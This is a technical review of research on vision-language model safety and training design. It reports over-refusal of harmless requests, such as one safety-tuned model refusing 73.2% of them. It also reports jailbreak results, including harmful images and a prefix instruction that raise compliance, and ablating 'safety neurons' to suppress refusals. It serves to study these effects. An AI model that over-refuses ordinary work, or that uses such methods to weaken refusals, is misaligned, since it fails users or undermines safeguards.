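The VLM also refused fewer harmless requests. Its refusal rate on XSTest, which contains innocent questions such as how to "kill" a Python process, fell from 68.0% to 19.6%. LLaMA-2-Chat was evidently overcautious before visual training, which made it more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests. The weight gap therefore probably overstates how much worse the model became at distinguishing between them.

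Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, compared three VLMs with their original language models:

| VLM | Original language model |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Vicuna 13B |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Qwen-Chat 7B |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | InternLM2-Chat 7B |

The researchers asked 40 questions on prohibited topics, first alone and then with each of four jailbreak prompts, and labelled all 1,800 answers by hand. Every VLM gave more harmful answers than its original language model. For LLaVA, the paper reports "27.50% and 6% more harmful content" than Vicuna, with and without jailbreak prompts respectively. It doesn't state whether these are percentage points. If they are, the first figure corresponds to 44 more harmful answers to the 160 jailbreak questions.

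These gaps include any effect of the blank image that the researchers used in place of text-only input, so they are not pure weight gaps. In the tests described earlier, a blank image alone raised the attack success rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 39 points, while Tu and colleagues found a weight gap of 4 points for that model on plain requests. The two studies used different requests, so their numbers can't be combined exactly. But some of what Pantazopoulos and colleagues attribute to forgetting during visual training may be a reaction to the blank image.

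### Why safety tuning and visual tuning might conflict

Lee and colleagues argue that visual training disturbs the layers that support refusal, and that safety tuning and visual tuning push a model in different directions.

The first claim was tested by giving the original LLaMA-2-Chat and the VLM the same harmful questions and comparing their internal vectors layer by layer. The cosine similarity was close to 1.0 in the earliest layers and about 0.2 in the deepest. It was about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had linked to recognising harmful requests. Since the deeper layers changed even more, these similarity scores don't show that layers 6 to 14 caused the loss of safety. Better evidence is that freezing those layers during visual training preserved more safety on text than freezing the later ones.

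For the second claim, they trained one version of the VLM on more conversations about images and another on VLGuard, a safety dataset with images. They then tested both on harmful requests. The extra conversations had barely changed the internal vectors, but the safety data had lowered their similarity to the earlier model's to nearly 0.7 in the higher layers.

This result would be expected even if the two kinds of training were compatible. The VLM already complied with many harmful requests, so more conversations about images had little reason to change its answers, whereas safety tuning is meant to change them. Evidence of a conflict would have to show that improving one ability makes the other worse. The scores of three models trained from LLaMA-2-Chat are more useful here:

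| Safety data | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Harmless requests refused | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3 |
| mixed into visual instruction tuning | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1 |
| added afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3 |

Mixing in the safety data worked well on images and had almost no downside, but it helped only a little on text. The visual data probably interfered with refusals on text, because the same safety dataset, VLGuard, brought the text rate down to 0.7% when it was used last in training. That result makes a shortage of text-only examples in VLGuard a less likely explanation. However, the model trained on safety data last also refused 73.2% of harmless requests, so its low text rate partly reflects a general tendency to refuse.

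Almost the whole drop in its general score comes from one of three tests, MME, where the score fell from 61.2 to 2.0. MME consists of yes/no questions, and guessing would get about half of them right. A score of 2.0 therefore suggests that the model refused to answer, or answered in a form the scoring didn't accept, rather than that it lost the ability to interpret images.

Lee and colleagues then averaged the weights of the safety-tuned model and the one trained on more conversations:

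θ = 0.4 θ_safety + 0.6 θ_conversation

The merged model was about as safe as the first model and nearly as capable as the second. If the two kinds of training had required opposite changes to the weights, averaging should have largely cancelled those changes. The conflict therefore seems to come from training on both kinds of data, together or in sequence, rather than from a basic incompatibility between understanding images and refusing harmful requests.

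### What an image adds in newer models

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested ten VLMs, most from 2025 or 2026. The table shows how often six of the ten refused the same written requests. The last column gives the change in compliance when a harmful image is added.

| Model | No image | Blank image | Harmful image | Image gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 76.9% | +13.8 |
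| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.1% | −1.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.2% | 91.5% | +0.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% | −5.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 67.8% | +11.4 |

Across all ten models, the average image gap is only 1.7 points, but individual models show large effects in both directions. A harmful image made Qwen2.5-VL-7B less safe and Qwen3-VL-2B more cautious. In about half of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-7B switched from refusing to complying, it mentioned the image first. For Qwen3-VL-2B, a blank image raised refusals as much as a harmful one did, so the increase can't be due to the model recognising harm in the picture.

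The small average may not apply to other requests. The researchers chose these 472 because models consistently refused them as text, so they are probably some of the hardest requests to get a model to answer by adding an image.

The models refused less reliably when only the image was harmful. The researchers paired each harmful image with the same neutral question, which asked for the steps of the activity shown. Refusal rates ranged from 10.4% for GLM-4.1V to 93.4% for Qwen3.5-9B. When the image contained the harmful request as readable text, the range was 61.7% to 100%. Refusals learned from text evidently carry over better to words in a picture than to photographs. But some of the difference may come from models failing to recognise the activity.

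### Inherited safety or later training?

Some argue that a VLM inherits most of its safety from its language model, so developers should start from a safe one. Others argue that safety depends mainly on how the VLM is trained after the vision encoder is attached. If the first view is right, VLMs that share a backbone should have similar safety scores, whereas under the second, scores should be similar among VLMs trained the same way, even when their backbones differ.

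*SafeBench* (Ying, Liu et al., 2024) tested 21 VLMs on 2,300 harmful requests with matching images, and used a panel of five language models to judge the answers. On a smaller set of 500 requests, it also compared VLMs with their original language models in six groups. The VLMs had higher attack success rates in every group except the one with Yi-VL-6B. These comparisons cannot separate the weight gap from the image gap, because the VLMs received images and were not also tested on text alone.

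Two of the VLMs, Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-V 2.6, share the Qwen2-7B backbone but have attack success rates of 36.4% and 30.5%. Ying and colleagues conclude that a VLM's safety doesn't depend solely on its backbone. That is right, but the full benchmark also allows the opposite comparison, between VLMs from one family with different backbones:

| In common | Models | Attack success rates | Difference, points |
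|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B backbone | Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 36.4% and 30.5% | 5.9 |
| Vicuna 7B backbone | CogVLM and LLaVA-1.6 | 47.1% and 40.6% | 6.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 family | Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B backbones | 40.6% and 32.5% | 8.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 family | Vicuna 7B and Vicuna 13B backbones | 40.6% and 21.7% | 18.9 |

In these four pairs, changing the backbone matters at least as much as changing everything else. This is some evidence that the backbone influences safety, but not necessarily that VLMs inherit safety from it. The 13B Vicuna, for example, may do better because it is larger. A small difference between two VLMs with the same backbone also doesn't show that they kept its safety. Both VLMs built on Qwen2-7B were far less safe than Qwen2-7B itself, which had an attack success rate close to zero.

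Even the safety ranking of the two Qwen2-based models is slightly uncertain. On the smaller set, the paper gives 25.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B and 30.5% for MiniCPM-V 2.6, which would make Qwen2-VL safer. But MiniCPM-V's score on the full benchmark is also 30.5%, so the figure may have been copied from there.

Qwen-VL-Chat is the strongest evidence in these tests that the pipeline affects safety. Its original language model, Qwen-7B, was less safe than Qwen2-7B, but attacks on Qwen-VL-Chat succeeded only 10.4% of the time, compared with 36.4% for Qwen2-VL-7B. With three jailbreak methods, however, attacks on Qwen-VL-Chat succeeded 50% to 68% of the time, about as often as attacks on MiniCPM-V 2.6.

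Lee and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison than these released models allow. They gave the same visual training to LLaMA-2-Chat 7B and Tulu-2 7B, which have the same architecture. LLaMA-2-Chat had been trained with human feedback, whereas Tulu-2 had only had supervised fine-tuning.

| Original language model | Attack success, text | Attack success, images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | 54.4% | 96.2% |
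| Tulu-2 7B | 64.7% | 95.4% |

On text, the VLM built on LLaMA-2-Chat was still 10.3 points safer. With images, it had no advantage, although rates this close to 100% leave little room for a difference. Lee and colleagues don't report Tulu-2's rate before visual training, so it isn't clear how much of LLaMA-2-Chat's original advantage remained.

Keeping LLaMA-2-Chat and changing the later training had a far larger effect. Adding VLGuard lowered the attack success rate with images from 96.2% to 3.1% or less (see the earlier table). So in these 7B models, safety inherited from the language model made a modest difference on text, while later training largely determined safety with images. The improvement depended on including safety data in that training, since ordinary visual training mostly removed the model's existing safety.

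### Safety neurons in the finished backbone

The results so far show how often a VLM refuses, but not which parts of the backbone produce the refusal. Li, Zhang and colleagues searched for individual neurons that control it. Here, a neuron is a single number in the output of one layer's components. Their method has three steps:

1. Compare neurons when the model refuses a harmful request and when it answers a harmless one. This reduces about a million neurons to roughly 2,000 candidates.
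2. Replace a candidate's value with its average on harmless requests, and measure how much less likely the model becomes to begin with a refusal such as "I cannot". Keep the neuron if its effect clearly exceeds that of 300 control neurons.
3. Switch off the confirmed neurons and search again, because others may take over their role.

For a harmful request, the effect of neuron n is

Δₙ = P(refusal | normal value) − P(refusal | harmless average)

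With written requests, the search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total. Switching them off lowered refusals of harmful requests by 43 points on average, ranging from 8 points in Qwen3.5-9B to 87 in Qwen3-VL-2B. With harmful images and a neutral question, switching off the same neurons lowered refusals by about 20 points. The same search on image data found at most nine neurons per model. Switching those off raised refusals of new images in some models and lowered them in others.

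This suggests that VLMs reuse part of their text refusal mechanism when the harm is in an image. It is weaker evidence that VLMs have no separate, compact mechanism for refusing harmful images. Switching off 100 neurons can naturally do more than switching off five, and the researchers changed only the language backbone, so they could not have found a mechanism in the encoder or projector. In some models, switching off the text neurons mainly removed standard refusal phrases and did not make the model much more likely to comply.

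The location of these neurons doesn't show that a VLM inherited its safety from its language model, because safety training after the encoder was attached could have created them in the same network. The four of the ten models that the researchers class as natively multimodal also show much the same pattern as the six that began as text-only language models.

A direct test could use a model such as Qwen3-VL-8B and the text-only Qwen3 model it started from. Researchers would find the safety neurons in the text-only model, then switch off the neurons at the same positions in the VLM. If the VLM's refusals fell much more than they did after switching off equally many random neurons in the same layers, at least part of its refusal mechanism would predate visual training. Researchers could also send the 472 requests to the text-only model to measure the missing A₀ and calculate the weight gap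 for a current model.

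## Freezing and unfreezing parts during training

A weight gap, as defined in the previous section, can only arise if training changes the language model's weights, so developers can prevent one by freezing the language model. Researchers can also train the same model with different parts frozen to find out where a change in hallucination or safety comes from. These comparisons are easy to misread because freezing a part also reduces the number of trained weights and can change the best learning rate.

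### What each freezing pattern can show

With no image, only the language model runs. If visual training leaves its weights unchanged, the VLM answers text-only requests exactly as the original language model did, given the same chat template and system message. It is then just as safe on text, and any loss of safety with images must come through the visual input. If training updates the weights, the loss can come from the visual input, the changed weights or both.

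| Parts in training | Can text-only answers change? | Possible sources of a change with images |
|---|---|---|
| Projector | no | the projector's output |
| Projector and language model | yes | the projector's output, the language model's weights |
| Encoder, projector and language model | yes | all three parts |
| New cross-attention layers, with the language model frozen | no, if text-only input bypasses the new layers | the new layers, and the encoder if it is also trained |

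The setup in the first row shows the projector's effect most clearly. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes a model built this way so that the projector alone has to map image features into the language model's existing representations.

In LLaVA-style models, visual instruction tuning seems to work mostly through the language model. *Vision-Flan* (2024) reports that training only the projector in this stage lowered scores considerably, while training only the language model did about as well as training both. It also reports that the finished models kept more than 90% of their performance on most tasks when given back the projector from before this stage. The tests included POPE, but 90% is a loose standard for hallucination, since a model could fall from 86 to 78 on POPE and still meet it.

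### A frozen language model can still behave differently

Freezing the language model preserves its answers to text, but not its behaviour when there is an image. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* connected a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, by training only a projector with 50 million parameters. The example answers in the first round of training had an empty reasoning block, and the model then tended to skip its reasoning when it received an image. Reinforcement learning on maths problems presented as images restored the reasoning, again by changing only the projector.

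The projector had evidently learned to influence how the language model answers, as well as pass on what the image shows. A projector trained only on compliant answers might weaken refusals in the same way, but the researchers tested general abilities rather than safety.

On questions about several images, the frozen model also often gave answers in which the scoring program could not find a choice. This happened in 44.5% of answers when the model received the images, and in 1.7% when it received the same questions without them. The language model's weights were identical in both tests, so the visual input must have caused the difference, probably because the training data had only single images.

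### How Meta froze Llama 3

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta added vision to Llama 3 by inserting a cross-attention layer after every fourth layer of the language model. Meta trained these new layers together with the vision encoder but kept the language model frozen "to maintain text-only performance". It trained the encoder because this improved results, especially at reading text in images. Text tokens go only through the language backbone, so a request without an image should get the same answer as from the text-only Llama 3.

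Training Llama 3's cross-attention layers was still a large job, even with the language model frozen. For the largest Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, these layers have about 100 billion. That is about 2,000 times as many as the GLM-5.2 projector has, although both projects froze the language model.

The developers first trained the visual parts with the pretrained language model, then replaced it with the instruction-tuned version and continued training only the encoder and the new layers. Such a direct swap of the language model is rare. Measuring how often attacks with images succeed immediately before and after the swap would show how much safety the instruction-tuned weights add, since the visual parts are identical at both points.

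### The dispute over training the encoder

In 2024, Karamcheti and colleagues tested two changes to LLaVA-1.5's training. Dropping the projector-only stage slightly improved the average result (p = 0.00558) and saved 20–25% of the training cost. Training the vision encoder along with the other parts lowered the average result (p = 0.00381), with the largest drops on tests that ask for an object's coordinates. Both p-values are for results combined across twelve tests, only one of which measures hallucination.

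Later that year, Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) reported the opposite on both points in *Cambrian-1*. They combined Vicuna-1.5-7B with each of 23 vision encoders and kept the hyperparameters the same across training methods. Training the projector first raised scores, and increasing the data for this stage from 0.5 to 1.2 million examples raised them further. Training the encoder raised scores on general questions, on reading text and charts, and on tests of visual skills such as judging depth, but made little difference on questions that depend on knowledge.

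The amount of data explains only part of this conflict. The two groups used similar amounts of instruction data (665,000 and 737,000 examples), but Tong and colleagues used about twice as many examples in the projector-only stage. A better-trained projector could protect the encoder, because a randomly initialized one gives it unhelpful updates early in training. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Karamcheti and colleagues found that training the encoder hurt performance both with and without the projector-only stage.

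When trained on more data (5 million instruction examples) with the encoder unfrozen, Tong and colleagues' DINOv2 model roughly caught up with their CLIP model on visual skills. Experiments that compare encoders while keeping them frozen may therefore favour those already trained on captions, such as CLIP.

The learning rate is another likely cause. Karamcheti and colleagues used the same rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, for all their single-stage runs. An early study, *eP-ALM* (2023), could train its pretrained parts without significant damage only at a rate of 10⁻⁷, a hundred times lower than the rate for its new connecting layers. If η is the encoder's learning rate and S(η) the resulting score, then

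highest S(η) over all η ≥ 0 ≥ S(0) = score with a frozen encoder

Freezing the encoder is the same as training it with a learning rate of zero, so apart from random variation, the best learning rate can't do worse than freezing on the score used to choose it. The drop in performance that Karamcheti and colleagues found is therefore evidence only against training the encoder at their settings. But a learning rate chosen to improve answers to general questions could still increase hallucination.

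The third explanation is that the effect depends on the task. Karamcheti and colleagues found the worst losses on tests that require coordinates, and Tong and colleagues used no such tests. In robot control, the evidence favours training the encoder. *OpenVLA* (2024) started from two of Karamcheti and colleagues' models and found that training the encoder significantly raised success rates. In *VLM4VLA* (2026), freezing the encoder lowered scores on the Simpler robot benchmark by 21 to 42 points across three models. The researchers suggest this is because robot scenes differ too much from the images the encoder was trained on earlier.

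The effect can be small when the images are more familiar. *Circle-RoPE* (2025) compared freezing the encoder with training it in a 3B model after 800 training steps. Training the encoder raised scores by 1.7 points on a diagram test and 1.2 on MMMU, but lowered them by 0.6 and 1.1 on two versions of MMMU-Pro.

None of these results in favour of training the encoder comes from a test designed for hallucination or harmful requests. The closest is a set of counting questions in Tong and colleagues' benchmark, where the correct answer is sometimes zero.

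### LoRA and full training of the language model

LoRA is a compromise between freezing a model and training all of its weights. It leaves an original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two smaller trained matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, B could be 4,096 by 64 and A 64 by 4,096. LoRA then trains about 524,000 numbers, or 3% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. The language model uses W, which changes, so its answers to text-only requests can change too, unless the developer switches off BA for those requests. Papers sometimes still call the language model "frozen" in this setup.

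Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, compared both methods in LLaVA-1.5. They sent harmful written requests, without images, to the VLMs and to the original Vicuna models. In a second test, they added an instruction to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's". These are the attack success rates, in percent:

| Training of the language model | 7B, plain | 7B, with added instruction | 13B, plain | 13B, with added instruction |
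|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Vicuna) | 3.3 | 69.4 | 0.4 | 49.8 |
| Full | 6.5 | 78.3 | 2.1 | 74.2 |
| LoRA | 10.6 | 82.3 | 4.4 | 82.7 |
| Full, flagged examples removed | 5.8 | 73.3 | 1.7 | 63.5 |
| LoRA, flagged examples removed | 6.0 | 76.0 | 1.0 | 63.3 |

The first row also shows what a VLM with a frozen Vicuna would score, since its text-only answers would be identical to Vicuna's own. Both kinds of training made the models less safe, and LoRA had the larger effect even though it changes fewer parameters. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a few harmful examples. A safety classifier had flagged 247 examples in the LLaVA data, and retraining without them nearly removed the difference between the two methods.

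That fits their explanation, but the evidence is limited. The flagged examples make up less than 0.04% of the instruction data. Each result in the table comes from one trained model, so some of the change after removing the flagged examples could be variation between training runs. Retraining on the original data with several other seeds would show how large that variation is. With about 500 requests per test, the 4.2-point gap between LoRA and full training on plain requests in the 7B models is about 2.4 standard errors, which doesn't account for variation between training runs. The scoring also counted any answer with none of the listed refusal phrases as a successful attack.

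LoRA can also make a model safer if the training data are designed to improve safety. *SPA-VL* (2024) used LoRA for preference optimisation on 30,000 safety examples. One version lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's average rate of unsafe answers on MM-SafetyBench, an image-based test, from 20.5% to 9.8%. The paper describes the LoRA results as less pronounced than those from its main experiments.

Scores from the two papers can't be combined. *SPA-VL* reports an attack success rate of 98.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on plain AdvBench requests before safety training, whereas Zong and colleagues report 6.5% for the same model on AdvBench. Differences in testing can evidently affect scores far more than the choice between LoRA and full training.

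*Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that LoRA did better than full training on hallucination in Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over three seeds. LoRA also did better on captions, general questions and reasoning. But the paper cites this as support for keeping the encoder frozen, so full training may have updated the encoder as well. If so, the comparison can't show whether LoRA is a better way to train the language model.

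*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that LoRA made text-only reasoning models about as safe as full training did, with less loss of reasoning ability. Because the study didn't involve images, the results don't show whether LoRA reduces safety failures that start with the visual input.

### How an unmatched comparison misleads

Training a model with its language model frozen keeps the language model's weights unchanged, but it also means that fewer weights are trained. A learning rate chosen for the frozen version may also not suit the unfrozen one, and the reverse is true too. If the frozen version hallucinates less, the measured difference includes all of these effects, so it doesn't by itself show that changing the language model's weights causes hallucination.

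The Idefics2 experiments in *What matters when building vision-language models?* show how much this can matter. They compared two designs with the encoder and language model either frozen or trained with LoRA. These are average scores on four general benchmarks:

| Design | Encoder and language model frozen | Both trained with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Resampler tokens in the input sequence | 60.3 | 69.5 |
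| Cross-attention layers | 66.7 | 67.3 |

Cross-attention is 6.4 points ahead when both pretrained parts are frozen and 2.2 points behind when LoRA updates them. In the frozen comparison, it also had about 2 billion trainable parameters, compared with 0.7 billion for the other design. Part of its lead could come from this difference. (The paper's text gives the gain from LoRA in the first row as 12.9 points, but the scores in its table differ by 9.2.)

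The researchers used LoRA because full training of the first design was unstable, even at much lower learning rates. They suggest that LoRA also explains why they disagree with Karamcheti and colleagues about training the encoder. That may be right, but they applied LoRA to the encoder and the language model together, so the 9.2-point gain can't be credited to either one alone. Their next model, Idefics3, didn't have the same instability, but they still chose a variant of LoRA to save computation. In *Building and better understanding vision-language models*, they say that careful full training could do better.

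*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) gives the clearest example of a learning rate changing the conclusion. It compared LoRA with full training for a text classifier that detects unsafe prompts, with 15 seeds per method. At the original learning rates, full training was about 2.1 points more accurate, but the result was inconclusive. After the researchers tuned each method's rate separately on validation data, LoRA scored 84.45% and full training 84.07%, making them equivalent within one point.

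The new rate also reduced LoRA's standard deviation across seeds from 1.99 to 0.65 points. If both methods varied by 1.99 points and each had only three seeds, the standard error of the difference would be

√(2 × 1.99² / 3) ≈ 1.6 points

A study of that size could easily miss a real difference of two points, or report one that doesn't exist.

### Matched controls

1. Choose the learning rate separately for every freezing pattern, and for each part within it, using data that the final test doesn't include. For the encoder, include a rate of zero. Short trial runs may not be enough, because Meta's developers found that a rate chosen in small experiments didn't suit Llama 3's much longer visual training.
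2. Report the number of trainable weights, and match it in at least one comparison. For example, adding 50 million LoRA weights to the encoder in one model and 50 million to the language model in another would test where additional training helps most.
3. Use the same data in every run. Removing LLaVA-1.5's projector-only stage also removes 558,000 captions, so a fair single-stage model should see those captions during its only stage.
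4. Train several seeds for each pattern and record scores during training, as in the projector protocol.
5. Run the no-image, blank-image and normal-image tests described earlier, with harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

When the language model is frozen, researchers can also compare the VLM's log-probabilities on text-only prompts with those of the original language model. The two should match, apart from small numerical differences. If they don't, researchers should find the cause before attributing a safety difference to images.

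To separate the two ways safety can be lost, researchers could train the same model twice, once with the language model frozen and once with it trained, applying all of these controls both times. If attack success with images rises equally in both runs, the loss doesn't require changes to the language model's weights. If it rises only when the language model is trained, the loss does require those changes, although they may do harm only in combination with visual tokens. The text-only test can check this, because a loss that also appears without an image can't depend on visual tokens.

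## Crossing components with each other and with alignment training

Most experiments so far change one part of one reference model. Even Cocchi and colleagues, who varied both encoders and language models, trained only 13 of the 25 possible pairs. If an encoder's effect depends on the language model or on alignment training, a result from one reference model may not hold for another. Researchers can measure this dependence with a factorial design, in which they train models with different combinations of components and alignment training.

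### How single changes miss the best pair

In this invented example, the scores are CHAIR_I, so lower is better.

| | Language model 1 | Language model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder 1 | 16% (reference) | 18% |
| Encoder 2 | 17% | 10% |

A researcher who changes one part at a time trains the reference and the two models next to it in the table. Both changes increase hallucination, so the researcher keeps encoder 1 and language model 1 and never trains the best pair. If the two effects were additive, that pair would score 17 + 18 − 16 = 19%.

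Replacing the encoder raises the score by 1 point with language model 1 and lowers it by 8 with language model 2. By convention, the interaction is half the difference between these two effects, and the encoder's main effect is their average:

interaction = ½ [(10 − 18) − (17 − 16)] = −4.5 points

main effect of encoder = ½ [(10 − 18) + (17 − 16)] = −3.5 points

Box describes a similar interaction in *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box*. In one experiment, ball bearings lasted five times as long when two features of their design and treatment were increased together. He thinks earlier engineers probably missed this because they tested one factor at a time.

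The fourth model also makes the estimates of the main effects more precise because every model contributes to every comparison, as the textbook chapter *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* explains. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of σ, eight models covering every combination of two versions of three parts give each main effect a standard error of about 0.7σ. Changing one part at a time would take 16 training runs to reach the same precision.

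Changing one component at a time can still be a good way to search for a better model. *How One-Factor-at-a-Time Experimentation Can Lead to Greater Improvements Than Orthogonal Arrays* compared this approach with a standard fractional design in simulations based on data from five engineering systems. In some types of system, changing one factor at a time and keeping each change that helped gave better results on average. In the example above, this method would find the best pair if it started from encoder 2 with language model 1 and changed the language model first, but not if it started from the reference. It also doesn't estimate how much each component contributes.

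Liu and colleagues built LLaVA-1.5 by making nine changes to LLaVA, one after another. The last change, replacing the 7B language model with a 13B one, raised the MM-Vet score from 31.1 to 36.1, the largest gain of any step. They take this as a sign that the language model's ability matters for conversations about images. But they measured this gain on a model that already had the other eight changes, and the larger language model might have helped more or less in the original LLaVA. Testing every combination of the nine changes would take 2⁹ = 512 models.

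### Designs for the three parts

Three encoders, three projectors and three language models make 27 combinations, or cells. Two of each make eight, enough to estimate every main effect and interaction for those choices. A half-fraction design tests only four of those eight.

Call the encoder A, the projector B and the language model C, and label the two versions of each − and +. Setting C to the product of the signs of A and B gives one possible half-fraction. The scores here come from the example above, on the assumption that the projector has no effect at all:

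| Encoder (A) | Projector (B) | Language model (C) | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (−) | 1 (−) | 2 (+) | 18% |
| 2 (+) | 1 (−) | 1 (−) | 17% |
| 1 (−) | 2 (+) | 1 (−) | 16% |
| 2 (+) | 2 (+) | 2 (+) | 10% |

The projector's estimated effect is

(16 + 10)/2 − (18 + 17)/2 = −4.5 points

The useless projector seems to reduce hallucination by 4.5 points, which is exactly the size of the interaction between the encoder and the language model. The two effects are completely confounded because this design mixes each part's main effect with the interaction between the other two parts. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) explains that the calculated effect may then come from either source or from a mixture of them. The four models can therefore separate the parts' effects only if those interactions are negligible, and the earlier results on encoders and projectors give little reason to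 assume they are.

### Adding alignment training as a fourth factor

Alignment training (D) with two levels, absent and present, doubles the eight cells to 16. A half-fraction with D = ABC brings the number back to eight. With safety tuning as the alignment training, the runs could be:

| Run | Encoder (A) | Projector (B) | Language model (C) | Safety tuning (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CLIP (−) | pooled MLP (−) | Llama 3.1 8B (−) | no (−) |
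| 2 | SigLIP (+) | pooled MLP (−) | Llama 3.1 8B (−) | yes (+) |
| 3 | CLIP (−) | C-Abstractor (+) | Llama 3.1 8B (−) | yes (+) |
| 4 | SigLIP (+) | C-Abstractor (+) | Llama 3.1 8B (−) | no (−) |
| 5 | CLIP (−) | pooled MLP (−) | Qwen2.5 7B (+) | yes (+) |
| 6 | SigLIP (+) | pooled MLP (−) | Qwen2.5 7B (+) | no (−) |
| 7 | CLIP (−) | C-Abstractor (+) | Qwen2.5 7B (+) | no (−) |
| 8 | SigLIP (+) | C-Abstractor (+) | Qwen2.5 7B (+) | yes (+) |

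Here the main effects are clear of two-way interactions. Each is mixed only with a three-way interaction, such as A with BCD, and three-way interactions are usually smaller. But the two-way interactions are mixed in pairs:

- AB with CD
- AC with BD
- AD with BC

That is a serious drawback when asking whether alignment training works equally well with every component. These eight runs can't separate AD, the amount by which the effect of safety tuning depends on the encoder, from BC, an interaction between the projector and the language model.

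Running the other eight cells separates each pair. Purdue University's *Lecture 12* (2006) demonstrates this with a 16-run filtration experiment. The first half gave AD + BC = 19.0 and the second gave AD − BC = 14.25. Therefore:

AD = (19.0 + 14.25)/2 ≈ 16.6

BC = (19.0 − 14.25)/2 ≈ 2.4

In this case, attributing the whole 19.0 to AD would have been only slightly wrong. The main effect of C changed more, from 14.0 in the first half to 9.9 in all 16 runs, because the first estimate included a three-way interaction of 4.1.

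Another half-fraction, with D = AB, is usually a worse choice because it mixes A with BD, B with AD and D with AB. But it mixes CD only with the three-way interaction ABC, so it could suit a study meant only to test whether safety tuning works better with one language model than with another.

### What the designs cost

Liu and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-13B takes about one day to train on one machine with eight A100 GPUs, or roughly 192 GPU-hours. At that rate:

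| Design | Models | Machine-days | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-fraction of three parts | 4 | 4 | 768 |
| Two versions of each part | 8 | 8 | 1,536 |
| Two versions, three seeds | 24 | 24 | 4,608 |
| Three versions of each part | 27 | 27 | 5,184 |
| Three versions, three seeds | 81 | 81 | 15,552 |

These figures leave out testing, failed runs and the search for good learning rates. A 7B language model would cost less.

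Alignment training adds little compute if it comes last. Researchers can save each of the eight models, tune a copy and test both versions, so eight full training runs fill all 16 cells. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), safety-tuning took three to six hours on one GPU for each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Eight such runs would take at most 48 GPU-hours, about 3% of the GPU-hours needed to train the eight models, although the two figures are for different types of GPU.

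The half-fraction with D = ABC avoids only four of the short tuning runs here, because it still needs all eight combinations of encoder, projector and language model. It makes more sense when safety data are part of visual instruction tuning, as in one of Lee and colleagues' models, because there is then no untuned copy to save and each of the 16 cells needs its own full training run.

Testing each model before and after tuning also makes the gain from tuning more precise. A score can be written as

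score = effects of the chosen parts and tuning + u + e

where u is the luck of the original training run, which both copies share, and e is the remaining random variation. Subtracting one copy's score from the other removes u. A mixed-effects model, which combines fixed effects for the choices with random effects such as u, takes this into account. Treating the 16 scores as independent would overstate how precisely the study measures the components' own effects.

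### A crossed grid of 210 models

In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) have already paired 70 vision encoders with each of three language models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. They trained all 210 pairs with LLaVA's two training stages and data, keeping the encoder frozen. They describe this approach as prohibitively expensive when there are many candidates, and they aimed to find a way to predict an encoder's performance without training a VLM.

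One of their tests suggests that the ranking of encoders depends on the language model. For encoders that represent images with discrete codes, it compares VLM performance with scores on TokBench, which measures how well a decoder can reconstruct an image from those codes. The rank correlation between the accuracy of reconstructed text and VLM performance was +0.36 with Qwen3, −0.31 with Qwen2.5 and −0.98 with SmolLM2. An encoder's TokBench score is the same whichever language model it feeds, so the correlations must differ because the encoders' ranking by VLM performance changed.

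However, these correlations come from a test of only five encoders, and the grid has only one model per pair, so chance variation between training runs may explain part of the change. VLM performance is also an average over 11 benchmarks, only some of which concern hallucination. The paper reports results for each benchmark and pair, so hallucination could be analyzed separately. The grid does not vary projector design or alignment training.

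### Practical obstacles

A trained projector fits one encoder and one language model, so researchers have to train a new one in every cell. The design and training procedure stay the same across cells, but the weights differ, and even their number can change. The two-layer MLP with 21 million weights in the earlier example would have only 9 million if its hidden layer and output had width 2,560 instead of 4,096. The projector may also end up less well trained in one cell than in another. This would look like an interaction between the encoder and the language model, so researchers need to check that the projector in each cell has stopped improving.

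Some combinations don't work. For example, a language model that accepts at most 2,048 tokens can't take the 2,304 visual tokens of a 672-pixel image. If one cell of a 2×2 design is left empty, the interaction can't be calculated, so it is better to change the design for every cell, by pooling the tokens or choosing another encoder. Cross-attention is harder to include because its new layers have to be built into each language model, so it may be simpler to study in a separate experiment.

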